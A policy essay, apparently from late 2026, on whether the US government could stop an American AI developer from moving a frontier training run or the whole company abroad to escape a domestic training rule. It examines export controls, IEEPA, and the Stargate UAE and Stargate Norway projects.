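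A recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs limits what he can do under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Redwood Research thinks the ruling does not protect a departing company, because it dealt with tariffs, which are taxes, while a freeze is an outright restriction. The president has less power to take a company over than to stop it from leaving. He can't seize private property without authorization from Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired.

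The essay also says that taking intellectual property out of the country would be illegal. A reader replied that model weights don't seem to be under export control. That is now clearly right, because in November the Commerce Department deleted the only control written for them. The president could still try to block the transfer with an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But the act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's measures against TikTok. It is uncertain whether weights would count as informational materials.

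### Secrecy and the assets left behind

A company could not leave the US in secret, according to Redwood Research. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and the press would notice. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Nvidia has also built technology that can verify a chip's location. Banks, shippers and cloud companies would break the law if they helped with an illegal move, so the company would have little outside help.

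The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its American chips and investors, and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to avoid it. The US government could also threaten to cut off chip makers' access to American equipment and software if they supplied the company.

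American export law covers new chips as well as existing ones, even those made in Taiwan. One reader objected that over two years or more, only where companies make and install new hardware matters, and much of Nvidia's manufacturing is already outside the United States. The reader has a good point about existing hardware, because if a company's needs grew as fast as the largest single sites have, its current chips would be less than a tenth of what it needed in two years. But the export law would still apply to the new chips. The objection would be much stronger if someone could make equally good chips without American technology.

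People can leave the US more easily than companies can. Another reader pointed out that Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, hires from American developers, and that the US government lets foreign companies like it buy chips. The essay's author agreed that staff could move abroad, but replied that they couldn't take enough chips, money or intellectual property to keep their old company's lead. The author also expected a stronger political reaction if many people left at once than if they left a few at a time.

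### The political will to stop a company

Redwood Research compares a frontier AI company leaving the United States to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support stopping the company. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the government later bought a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel. Moving to an allied country might not help, since the United States has used secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country, to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran.

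The obvious objection is that the same government allows Nvidia to sell chips to China and lets companies build data centers in the Middle East. The essay's author accepted this as weak evidence that the administration is more permissive than the argument assumes. But the essay gives three reasons why a departure would be different:

- Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States.
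- They make other countries rely on American technology.
- The government can restrict chip sales later, but it can't easily make a company come back.

These are reasonable distinctions, but the prediction is untested because no frontier developer has tried to leave. The legal part of the argument is stronger than the political part. The president could delay a departure for a long time, even if a court later blocked some of the powers used to do it.

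### From a company to a single run

The political argument is much weaker for a single run. The developer's profits and most of its jobs would stay in the United States, the run would use American chips, and the developer would still be an American company when the run ended. By the essay's criteria, a single run abroad looks more like the chip sales the government tolerates than the developer leaving the country.

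If a training run moved abroad, the government would mainly lose the effect of its own rule. The president decides whether to use the export powers and IEEPA, and how much he minded the move would depend on whether he supported the rule. Congress could pass a training-stage rule that the president disliked and would not defend abroad. Trump may be such a president. In a September post, he called talk of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax, according to Kaleva's *Trump* (2026), a Finnish news report.

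A single run is also easier to keep secret, because the researchers don't have to relocate. The government might learn of the run only from the developer, an outside evaluator or a leak. The next table compares three ways of moving a run.

| Way of moving the run | Permission needed today | Main ways to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a foreign site whose chips already have licences | none beyond those licences and their conditions | pressure on the operator, or an order under IEEPA |
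| Ship the developer's own chips abroad | depends on the destination | a new licence requirement |
| Rent from a foreign owner | normally none | an order blocking payments, or pressure on the owner's chip supply |

Once Stargate UAE opens, OpenAI could train at a site that already has its export licences. The Commerce Department can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, but doing so would not switch off chips that are already running. It could also block spare parts, but an owner with a good stock could probably get through 100 days. To stop the run, the government would have to act against the developer or the operator directly. If the operator were American, an informal warning might be enough.

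The Redwood argument applies best to shipping existing chips. Sending the reference cluster abroad would mean exporting about 1,400 racks, and American exporters have to file shipment details with the government before such goods leave. The developer would not normally need a licence to ship to Norway, but the government could introduce a requirement within days, as it did for Malaysia in November. Much of the hardware also belongs to cloud companies, which need the Commerce Department's goodwill for their other exports.

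Export law gives the US government little direct power over a developer that rents a data center from a foreign owner, because the developer exports no chips. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies more directly. The president could use it to ban the rental payments, because the foreign owner has an interest in the lease. But he would have to describe an American company's rental, perhaps in an allied country, as part of an extraordinary foreign threat, and the company could challenge that in court. Pressuring the owner might work faster, because an owner that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason not to anger the US government over a tenant that will leave in 100 days.

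The government could therefore probably stop a run in all three cases, but only if it knew about the run and chose to act in time. If the government did nothing, a developer using an existing foreign cluster could go ahead. Congress could also extend the rule to American companies wherever they train, which would be simpler than using emergency powers. But passing a law would probably take longer than the run, so the law would mostly affect later runs.

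### Overseas campuses and the threatened tax

In 2025 the Trump administration encouraged American companies to work on data centers abroad. In May it announced the Abu Dhabi campus jointly with the Emirati government and said it would drop the Diffusion Rule and its limits on computing abroad. In July, Trump signed an order promoting exports of complete packages of American AI technology, including data center hardware. In the autumn the administration authorized the chip exports to the Gulf.

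Trump was less supportive when Google chose Finland. The company announced a €13 billion investment there on 9 September 2026 (Euronews, *Google to invest €13bn in Finnish data centres in major European push*, 2026). Five days later, according to Kaleva, Trump wrote that Google was going to Finland only because it found American permits too difficult, and that he wanted it to change its mind. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he was not very worried (Suopanki, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*, 2026). In early October, *Finnish town braces for change from Google data centres* (The Express Tribune, 2026) still described the investment as planned, and as Google's largest ever in Europe.

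On 20 November Trump went further, telling reporters at the White House that companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He said he would not allow such projects, then said companies could build them but would have to pay (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said the project in Finland would not go ahead.

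Trump gave no rate, date or definition for the tax, and said he had not yet told his own officials. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. By 5 December there was no public sign of an order or bill to carry out the threat, or of a company changing its plans in response. Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, reported that Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, had proposed an excise tax on data centers in October, but that was weeks before Trump spoke.

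Trump would have trouble imposing the tax without Congress. In *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, Bragg (2026) notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval. IEEPA looks like a poor basis for the tax after the tariff ruling. If Redwood Research reads that ruling correctly, the president could forbid a foreign project more easily than tax it.

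It would also be hard to decide which sites to tax. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, notes that cloud companies' foreign data centers often contain many AI chips but also do ordinary computing. Amazon had announced an €18 billion investment in Germany the month before, part of it for data centers. American companies need some foreign sites to serve customers quickly and reliably, and to comply with laws that require them to process data locally. A tax on all foreign data centers would affect far more than frontier training.

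The Commerce Department's actions that month had more effect. At least two chip makers suspended some shipments within days of the department's new chip rule, according to a Financial Times report cited by Deutscher. Yet the exception for American companies, also reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), came out only four days before Trump threatened to penalise them for building abroad. His remarks are better evidence of what he wants than of settled policy.

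If the tax became law, it would matter most to a developer that builds abroad ahead of a rule. If the rate were 10% of the capital cost, the tax on a site the size of the reference cluster would be $760 million, more than the owner's entire cost for the reference run. An American owner that rented out the site and recovered the tax over five years would add about $42 million to the price of renting it for 100 days. A foreign owner might owe nothing, because Trump spoke of taxing American companies.

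Redwood Research predicts that even gradually moving staff and data centers out of the country would cause a substantial backlash. Trump's reaction to Google fits that prediction, though so far it has been only verbal.

### Threats to leave

Redwood Research concludes that a company gains little by threatening to leave if the government can stop it from going. It also says that AI companies have used this threat before to prevent regulation, but it gives no examples. In the best-known cases, companies threatened to leave a market or a state, not to move a training run.

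In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, and would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to move. In October the attorney general let a revised plan go ahead and announced that OpenAI had committed to remain in the state.

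Google made a firmer threat in Australia in January 2021, when it said it would withdraw its search engine if the country passed a proposed law to make it pay news publishers. Parliament passed an amended version the next month. By then Google had signed deals with several publishers, and it kept its search engine in the country.

Companies have been more willing to withhold a product from a region than to leave it. In 2024 Meta kept its new models that could process images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. This cost Meta far less than leaving Europe would have, and it could reverse the decision at any time.

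These cases suggest that governments should be skeptical when companies talk of leaving, but such talk may still help a company. Google got a law it could accept, and lawmakers may soften a rule without learning whether the company would have left. The European and Australian governments also had no practical way to make a company keep serving their markets, while the US government has several ways to stop an American developer from moving its assets abroad.

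A developer's threat to move one training run abroad is more believable than a threat to move the whole company, because moving a run costs less and the developer can keep its staff and offices. But the developer needs access to a large foreign cluster that is ready to use. OpenAI may soon have one in Abu Dhabi, so lawmakers would have more reason to believe the threat from OpenAI than from a competitor that still had to find a site.

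## What Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway show about why companies build abroad

In 2025 OpenAI announced that Stargate, its data center program, would include large sites in Abu Dhabi and in Narvik, in northern Norway. No American training-stage rule was in force at the time, so neither site can be an example of a developer escaping one. But the two projects give some idea of the other reasons American companies build abroad, and each site could end up with a cluster large enough for the reference run.

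### The agreement in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to the UAE, he and the Emirati president unveiled a plan for a 5 GW campus of AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42.

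A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the first project on the campus, a 1 GW cluster with 200 MW due in 2026. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides security and networking. BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* names the builder as Khazna, which is majority-owned by G42 and already runs 29 data centers in the Emirates. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips too, which would make OpenAI a tenant. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full gigawatt at about $38 billion, while Reuters gives $30 billion.

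In return for the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* cites a New York Times report that G42 and its partners would invest a dollar in American data centers for every dollar they invested in the Emirates, reaching tens of billions in each country. The two governments also reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and for approved cloud providers, and promised stricter checks on customers. G42 would keep a fifth of the chips the Emirates could import each year, and American companies would get the rest, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*.

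OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* describes this as free access to an enhanced version, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention price.

The other 4 GW of the campus had no announced tenants. In October 2025 a G42 executive said the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

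### Iran's threat and the redesign

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The video included a purported map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

The site's location was not publicly known at the time. Two people later confirmed to Reuters, in a September report carried by The Straits Times, that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops and Iran targeted it during the war, so a data center nearby could be at risk even if Iran had no interest in AI.

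Emirati officials began to reconsider the campus soon after the first attacks. Four of Reuters' six sources said it would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials were also considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north. The redesign includes jamming equipment and drone and missile interceptors. It probably also includes blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

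These changes mostly affect the later phases. Two of the sources expected the first phase, Stargate UAE itself, to go ahead at its current site with some added protection. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to final or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42 said work was on track, and OpenAI reported "good progress". Both companies need to reassure customers and investors, so their statements are weak evidence that the war has caused no delay.

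### Whether the first 200 MW is running

The first 200 MW was probably not fully operating by 5 December 2026. Its target date had slipped from the third quarter to the end of the year, which was still within the 2026 date the partners originally promised.

In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, said the first phase of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By then, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June 2026, the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, 2026, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*). In late October, G42 still expected to open in 2026 but gave no date (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

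Epoch AI based its projected opening date of 1 December partly on a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late and is now due in December 2026. In November 2025, Khazna's Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected both to be ready at about the same time. It has not published a newer high-resolution satellite picture of the Abu Dhabi site.

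The partners do not seem to have announced the cluster's opening by 5 December. They publicised how much concrete they had poured, so they probably would not have opened it quietly. Some of the chips may already be running in tests, but the reference run needs all of them.

### From Stargate Norway to Microsoft

OpenAI's plan for Norway was less firm from the start. Its July 2025 announcement, *Introducing Stargate Norway*, describes a 230 MW site in Narvik that could later grow by 290 MW. The target was 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British cloud company, would design and build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian investment company. OpenAI said it would welcome the chance to be "an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers, but did not say it had signed a contract.

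OpenAI said it chose Narvik for the town's plentiful hydropower, low energy costs, cool climate and industrial base. Norwegian start-ups and scientists would get priority access to some of the computing capacity, and customers in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe could use what was left over.

By that autumn Microsoft had committed about $6.2 billion to the site. In April 2026 it agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, from the newer Rubin generation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at Narvik but had not reached an agreement with Nscale.

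OpenAI told ITPro that it was going ahead with its plans in Norway and would get computing capacity there through Microsoft, as it does elsewhere (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026). This is plausible, since Microsoft has long been one of its main suppliers. But OpenAI would have less control over Narvik than if it rented directly from Nscale, because Microsoft could decide how much capacity to offer and when.

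The site is also behind schedule. In June, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reported that the first Narvik data center would be ready in 2027. In September the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW, less than half the original 230 MW. Work had begun and was due to finish in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026).

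These dates make Epoch AI's projection of 265,000 H100e at Narvik by the end of 2026 look too early. The 30,000 Rubin chips alone would provide about that much, at almost nine H100e each, but Microsoft won't start renting them until 2027. A cluster large enough for the reference run is therefore more likely to open in Narvik in 2027.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its other project with Nscale, in April 2026, citing Britain's regulatory environment and energy prices. Google may rent the capacity instead, according to a Bloomberg report that ITPro cites.

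### What would count as evidence of a motive

Company announcements are a poor guide to motives because they are written for governments, investors and customers. OpenAI thanks Trump by name in its statement on Abu Dhabi. A company trying to escape American rules would be unlikely to say so in the same statement, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had no such motive. Companies' spending, contracts and concessions are better evidence.

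The next table lists seven possible motives, what would be good evidence for each, and how strong that evidence is for the two sites.

| Motive | Good evidence for it | Abu Dhabi | Narvik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | the host can supply electricity that is hard to get at home | moderate | strong for the planned site, weak for a gigawatt |
| Speed | the site opens sooner than a similar American one | weak | weak |
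| Foreign capital | local investors pay for much of the project | strong | moderate |
| Nearby users | local customers sign up, or need their data kept in the region | moderate | moderate |
| A government that wants computing at home | the government starts the project or pays for it | strong | weak |
| US diplomacy | Washington negotiates the project and gets something in return | strong | weak |
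| Lighter rules on training | the decision follows a rule or a serious proposal, and the company secures the site for training | none | none |

### Power and speed

Power was the usual explanation for overseas data centers before either project existed. In late 2024, an article in Transformer quoted the researcher Konstantin Pilz, who blamed a "power crunch" in the United States. The American shortage was real, but the article exaggerated it by comparing an expected 130 GW of worldwide growth in AI data centers' power needs by 2030 with 30 GW of growth in American generation. Gulf countries had a record of building power plants quickly.

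Abu Dhabi does not have 5 GW of spare capacity, however. The first 200 MW would use about 2.1 TWh a year at full load, according to the newswire article *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (IT Business Net, 2026). That is two thirds of what all the data centers in the Emirates used in 2025, but only 1.2% of national electricity demand. By the same calculation, the whole campus would use about 30% of national demand. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts it at a quarter. Either way, the Emirates would have to build a lot of new generation for the later phases, and their advantage is that the government can order this and pay for it.

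Norway, by contrast, already has cheap power, but too many companies want it. Nscale hopes to build a 1 GW data center in Hemnes, south of Narvik, but Valle writes that this will be possible only if others drop out of a grid queue that is already full. So hydropower is a good explanation for a site of a few hundred megawatts in Narvik, but not for moving a large part of the industry to Norway. The savings are also limited, because electricity is under a tenth of the cost of a training run.

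Nscale's largest recent deal is in the United States. According to Fenstad, it has a six-year, $45 billion contract to supply computing from a gas-powered site in West Virginia, reportedly for Anthropic. That is more than seven times Microsoft's first commitment at Narvik. The West Virginia site is due to start operating in late 2027, not long after Narvik.

Neither overseas project has been faster than building in America. Land clearing in Abu Dhabi began in June 2025, so the first phase will have taken at least 18 months. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached about the same computing capacity in a little over 18 months. Narvik was supposed to have 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 and will miss that date.

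Companies care a lot about speed. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, in Loughton, because delays in getting power had set it back badly. On the record so far, speed would be a poor reason to choose Abu Dhabi or Narvik again, though OpenAI and Microsoft may well have expected both sites to be quick when they made their plans.

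### Foreign capital

Money is a much better explanation for Abu Dhabi. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) lists huge amounts of capital, especially from sovereign wealth funds, among the Gulf's main advantages, along with chip deals with the United States, cheap energy and political commitment.

If the deal works as described, OpenAI gets a cluster that G42 builds and probably equips, and G42 and its partners help pay for Stargate in the United States. OpenAI may also get investment in the company itself. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), regional funds were reportedly discussing in early November 2026 whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round. OpenAI had just signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. It would have good reason to want a large project there even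 if electricity were no cheaper than in Texas.

This motive also differs from looking for a place to train. The Emirati investors put money into both countries, so the deal increases computing in the United States as well as abroad. If G42 does match its investment dollar for dollar, half of its money goes to the United States, whose rules OpenAI would supposedly be escaping.

In Norway, Aker and Nscale were to pay for the building, and OpenAI was to rent part of it. But OpenAI also leases most of its computing at home, so a foreign landlord offers no special advantage unless it can raise money more cheaply or accepts more risk. When OpenAI and its prospective landlords failed to agree, Microsoft was ready to take the space. In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the joint venture for a larger stake in Nscale and became Nscale's biggest shareholder.

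### Users and host governments

American and Emirati officials presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a place to serve people nearby. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the Emirates to export AI services and has spoken of reaching four billion people. EconoTimes points out that this figure counts possible users, and that G42's announcement of the project named no overseas customers.

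Being closer to users is, by itself, a weak reason to build in the UAE. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would not notice the fraction of a second that a signal takes to cross the world and back. The delay matters more for spoken conversation, but a data center in Europe would remove much of that delay.

Governments and banks have a better reason to want a local site, because many do not want their data to leave the country. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In April 2026 the UAE government set a goal of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. If it follows through, it will be a large local customer.

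Besides buying services, the Emirati government negotiated the chip supply, controls the companies that build the campus, and can direct the utilities that power it. The project would not exist in this form without the government's support.

Norway's government seems to have been much less involved. OpenAI mentioned the country's "sovereign AI goals", but private companies planned and financed the site. Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025), a Norwegian newspaper investigation, reports that Narvik's councillors were called to an extraordinary meeting knowing only that it concerned an industrial investment. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back the papers afterwards. This looks more like a company asking for local approval than a government trying to attract AI. Microsoft presents Narvik as infrastructure for the whole of Europe.

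OpenAI promotes its foreign projects partly by appealing to this wish for national computing. Abu Dhabi was the first partnership in its OpenAI for Countries program, and OpenAI hoped to sign ten in the first phase. Describing a data center as a national asset helps win over the host government, so the description is better evidence of what governments want than of how OpenAI will use the chips.

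### Washington's part

The Emirati project seems to have depended on American approval. In 2024 Sam Altman reportedly discussed building data centers with the Emirates, then turned to sites in the United States after American officials objected. According to Transformer, Microsoft was still waiting that September for licences to ship some components for its own deal with G42. The Trump administration later took a more favourable view, and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE within months.

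Officials agreed to the deal because it brought Emirati money to the United States and made a wealthy country choose American AI technology over Chinese. The deal still divided Washington, according to the New York Times report that ETCentric cites.

Norway is a close American ally that did not normally need special permission for chips, so there was less to negotiate. OpenAI mentioned coordination with the US government in its Abu Dhabi announcement but not in its Norwegian one.

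### The case for avoidance

The timing suggests that OpenAI did not go abroad to avoid rules on training. California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that had required developers to report very large training runs to the government. The governor signed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, after OpenAI had announced both sites, and that law applies wherever a company trains.

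OpenAI's choices in Narvik and Abu Dhabi do not make sense if its main aim was to escape rules that it expected later. A company with that aim would want a firm contract, direct control of the chips and as little American involvement as possible. In Narvik, OpenAI let the contract go and now expects to use the site through another American company. In Abu Dhabi, it asked for the US government's help from the beginning.

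The overseas sites are also small next to some of OpenAI's other commitments. Stargate UAE is planned to reach 1 GW, while the campus OpenAI leased in August 2026 from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is 10 GW (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

Stargate UK is the only case in which OpenAI openly blamed regulation, and the regulation it blamed was British. OpenAI was willing to stop a foreign project partly over local rules, so it does consider rules when choosing sites. However, a company that hopes to return on better terms benefits from blaming things the government can change, and high power prices alone could have been enough to stop the project.

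Construction rules are more likely than rules on AI training to have pushed data centers out of the United States. Transformer's 2024 article mentions that regulators blocked an Amazon deal for nuclear power, and that a Meta project reportedly ended after a rare bee was found on the land. People who say that "regulation" drives AI abroad often mean permitting rules like these. Easier permitting would keep more data centers in the country, whatever the rules on training.

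### Training or serving users

OpenAI has not publicly committed either site to a single use. In their press release for Abu Dhabi, the partners promise "low latency inferencing", or answering users' requests quickly. But SemiAnalysis describes the campus as a hub for both training and inference, and the BBC reports that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to host the data centers that train powerful models.

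The same chips can be used for training and inference, so it isn't possible to tell from the hardware alone which one a site is for. The first phase should have about 100,000 Blackwell chips, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on slightly more than that.

The size of the site suggests that it is meant to serve more than the Emirates. If OpenAI used half of its 1.7 million H100e to serve users worldwide at the end of 2025, the first phase would equal about 30% of that computing. A country of around 11 million people would not need nearly that much for chatbots. But demand is growing quickly and AI agents use far more computing than chatbots, so a large regional business could fill the site. If that business is slow to appear, OpenAI will have spare capacity that it could use for training.

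Narvik is harder to judge. Microsoft sells cloud services across Europe, develops its own models and supplies OpenAI with computing power. It could use the Rubin chips for any of these, and could change how it uses them during the lease.

### Norway and EU law

Norway is outside the European Union but adopts many EU laws as a member of the European Economic Area, and in 2025 its government proposed legislation to bring in the AI Act. This makes little difference to a developer choosing where to train. The Act already covers developers that sell in Europe, wherever they train, and a developer that keeps its model for internal use would probably not come under it just by renting Norwegian chips.

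Data protection law matters a little more. A data center company in Norway that handles personal data for an American customer has its own duties under EU rules, even if the data is about Americans. Nscale might therefore ask for contract terms that an operator in Texas would not need.

If the EU introduced a training-stage rule, Norway's ties to the EU would probably put it under pressure to adopt the rule too, so a developer would have less certainty there than Norway's current rules suggest. The UAE has no such ties to the EU, but it depends much more on the United States than Norway does.

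### A refuge that Washington approved

Abu Dhabi would be a poor place to train a model against the wishes of the US government. The Emirates gave up AI ties with China to get American chips, and they will need many more to complete even the first gigawatt. Helping a single tenant with one training run would put that supply at risk. They also rely on the United States for much of their defence, which matters more now that Iran has threatened the site.

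The public terms between the American and Emirati governments are aimed at China and at chip smuggling. They reserve the computing for American companies and approved cloud providers, and OpenAI's use of the site fits them. Nothing in them stops an American company from training a model there that it could not train at home. If Congress passed a rule for training on American soil and the president chose not to extend it abroad, the Emirates could host the run without breaking any public promise to Washington.

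A developer would not need to move a training run to Abu Dhabi to avoid a state's rule. If California restricted training within its borders, the developer could use a cluster in Texas.

### How these sites could host a run later

A company that builds a data center abroad for one reason can later use it for another. Pilz made a similar argument in 2024, warning that the United States would have less influence over how companies used computing as more of it moved abroad. Even if a lawmaker is right to conclude from Abu Dhabi and Narvik that no company was trying to avoid American rules in 2025, companies could use foreign data centers to avoid them in 2028.

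Companies sometimes repurpose large clusters. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, and Anthropic now rents it mostly to serve subscribers. Switching from serving to training would require more checks on the network between the chips, but the partners describe the first phase in Abu Dhabi as a single 200 MW cluster.

OpenAI could make room for the run in Abu Dhabi by sending most of its Gulf users' requests to data centers in Europe or the United States for 100 days. It would already be paying for both sites, so the extra cost could be close to zero, lower than for any other way of moving the reference run. At that cost, the move would pass the break-even test if the rule at home delayed the run by more than the month or so needed to prepare the foreign cluster.

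The exchange would not work for every customer. Emirati ministries that chose the site to keep their data in the country would object to having it processed in Texas, and G42 may want part of the cluster for its own business. If G42 kept a fifth of the first phase, OpenAI would have about 202,000 H100e left and the run would take 125 days, which is still well within the economic limit.

OpenAI would find Narvik harder to use this way, because it would have to persuade Microsoft to give up the whole cluster. Microsoft could more easily use the cluster this way for a model of its own.

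A run of one million H100e would have to wait for the later buildings in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, but it assumes that construction of eight more buildings began within several months of December 2025. Epoch's last satellite picture showed no clear sign of those buildings, and the war started soon afterwards, so the date could easily be later.

Spreading the rest of the campus across the Emirates would make very large training runs harder but not impossible, because the sites would be close enough to link with fibre and share a run, with some loss of efficiency. At the price Epoch AI uses for new fibre, a 250 km link would cost around $15 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the data centers. If G42 rents those 4 GW to other American hyperscalers, several more developers will have a foreign cluster they could use for training.
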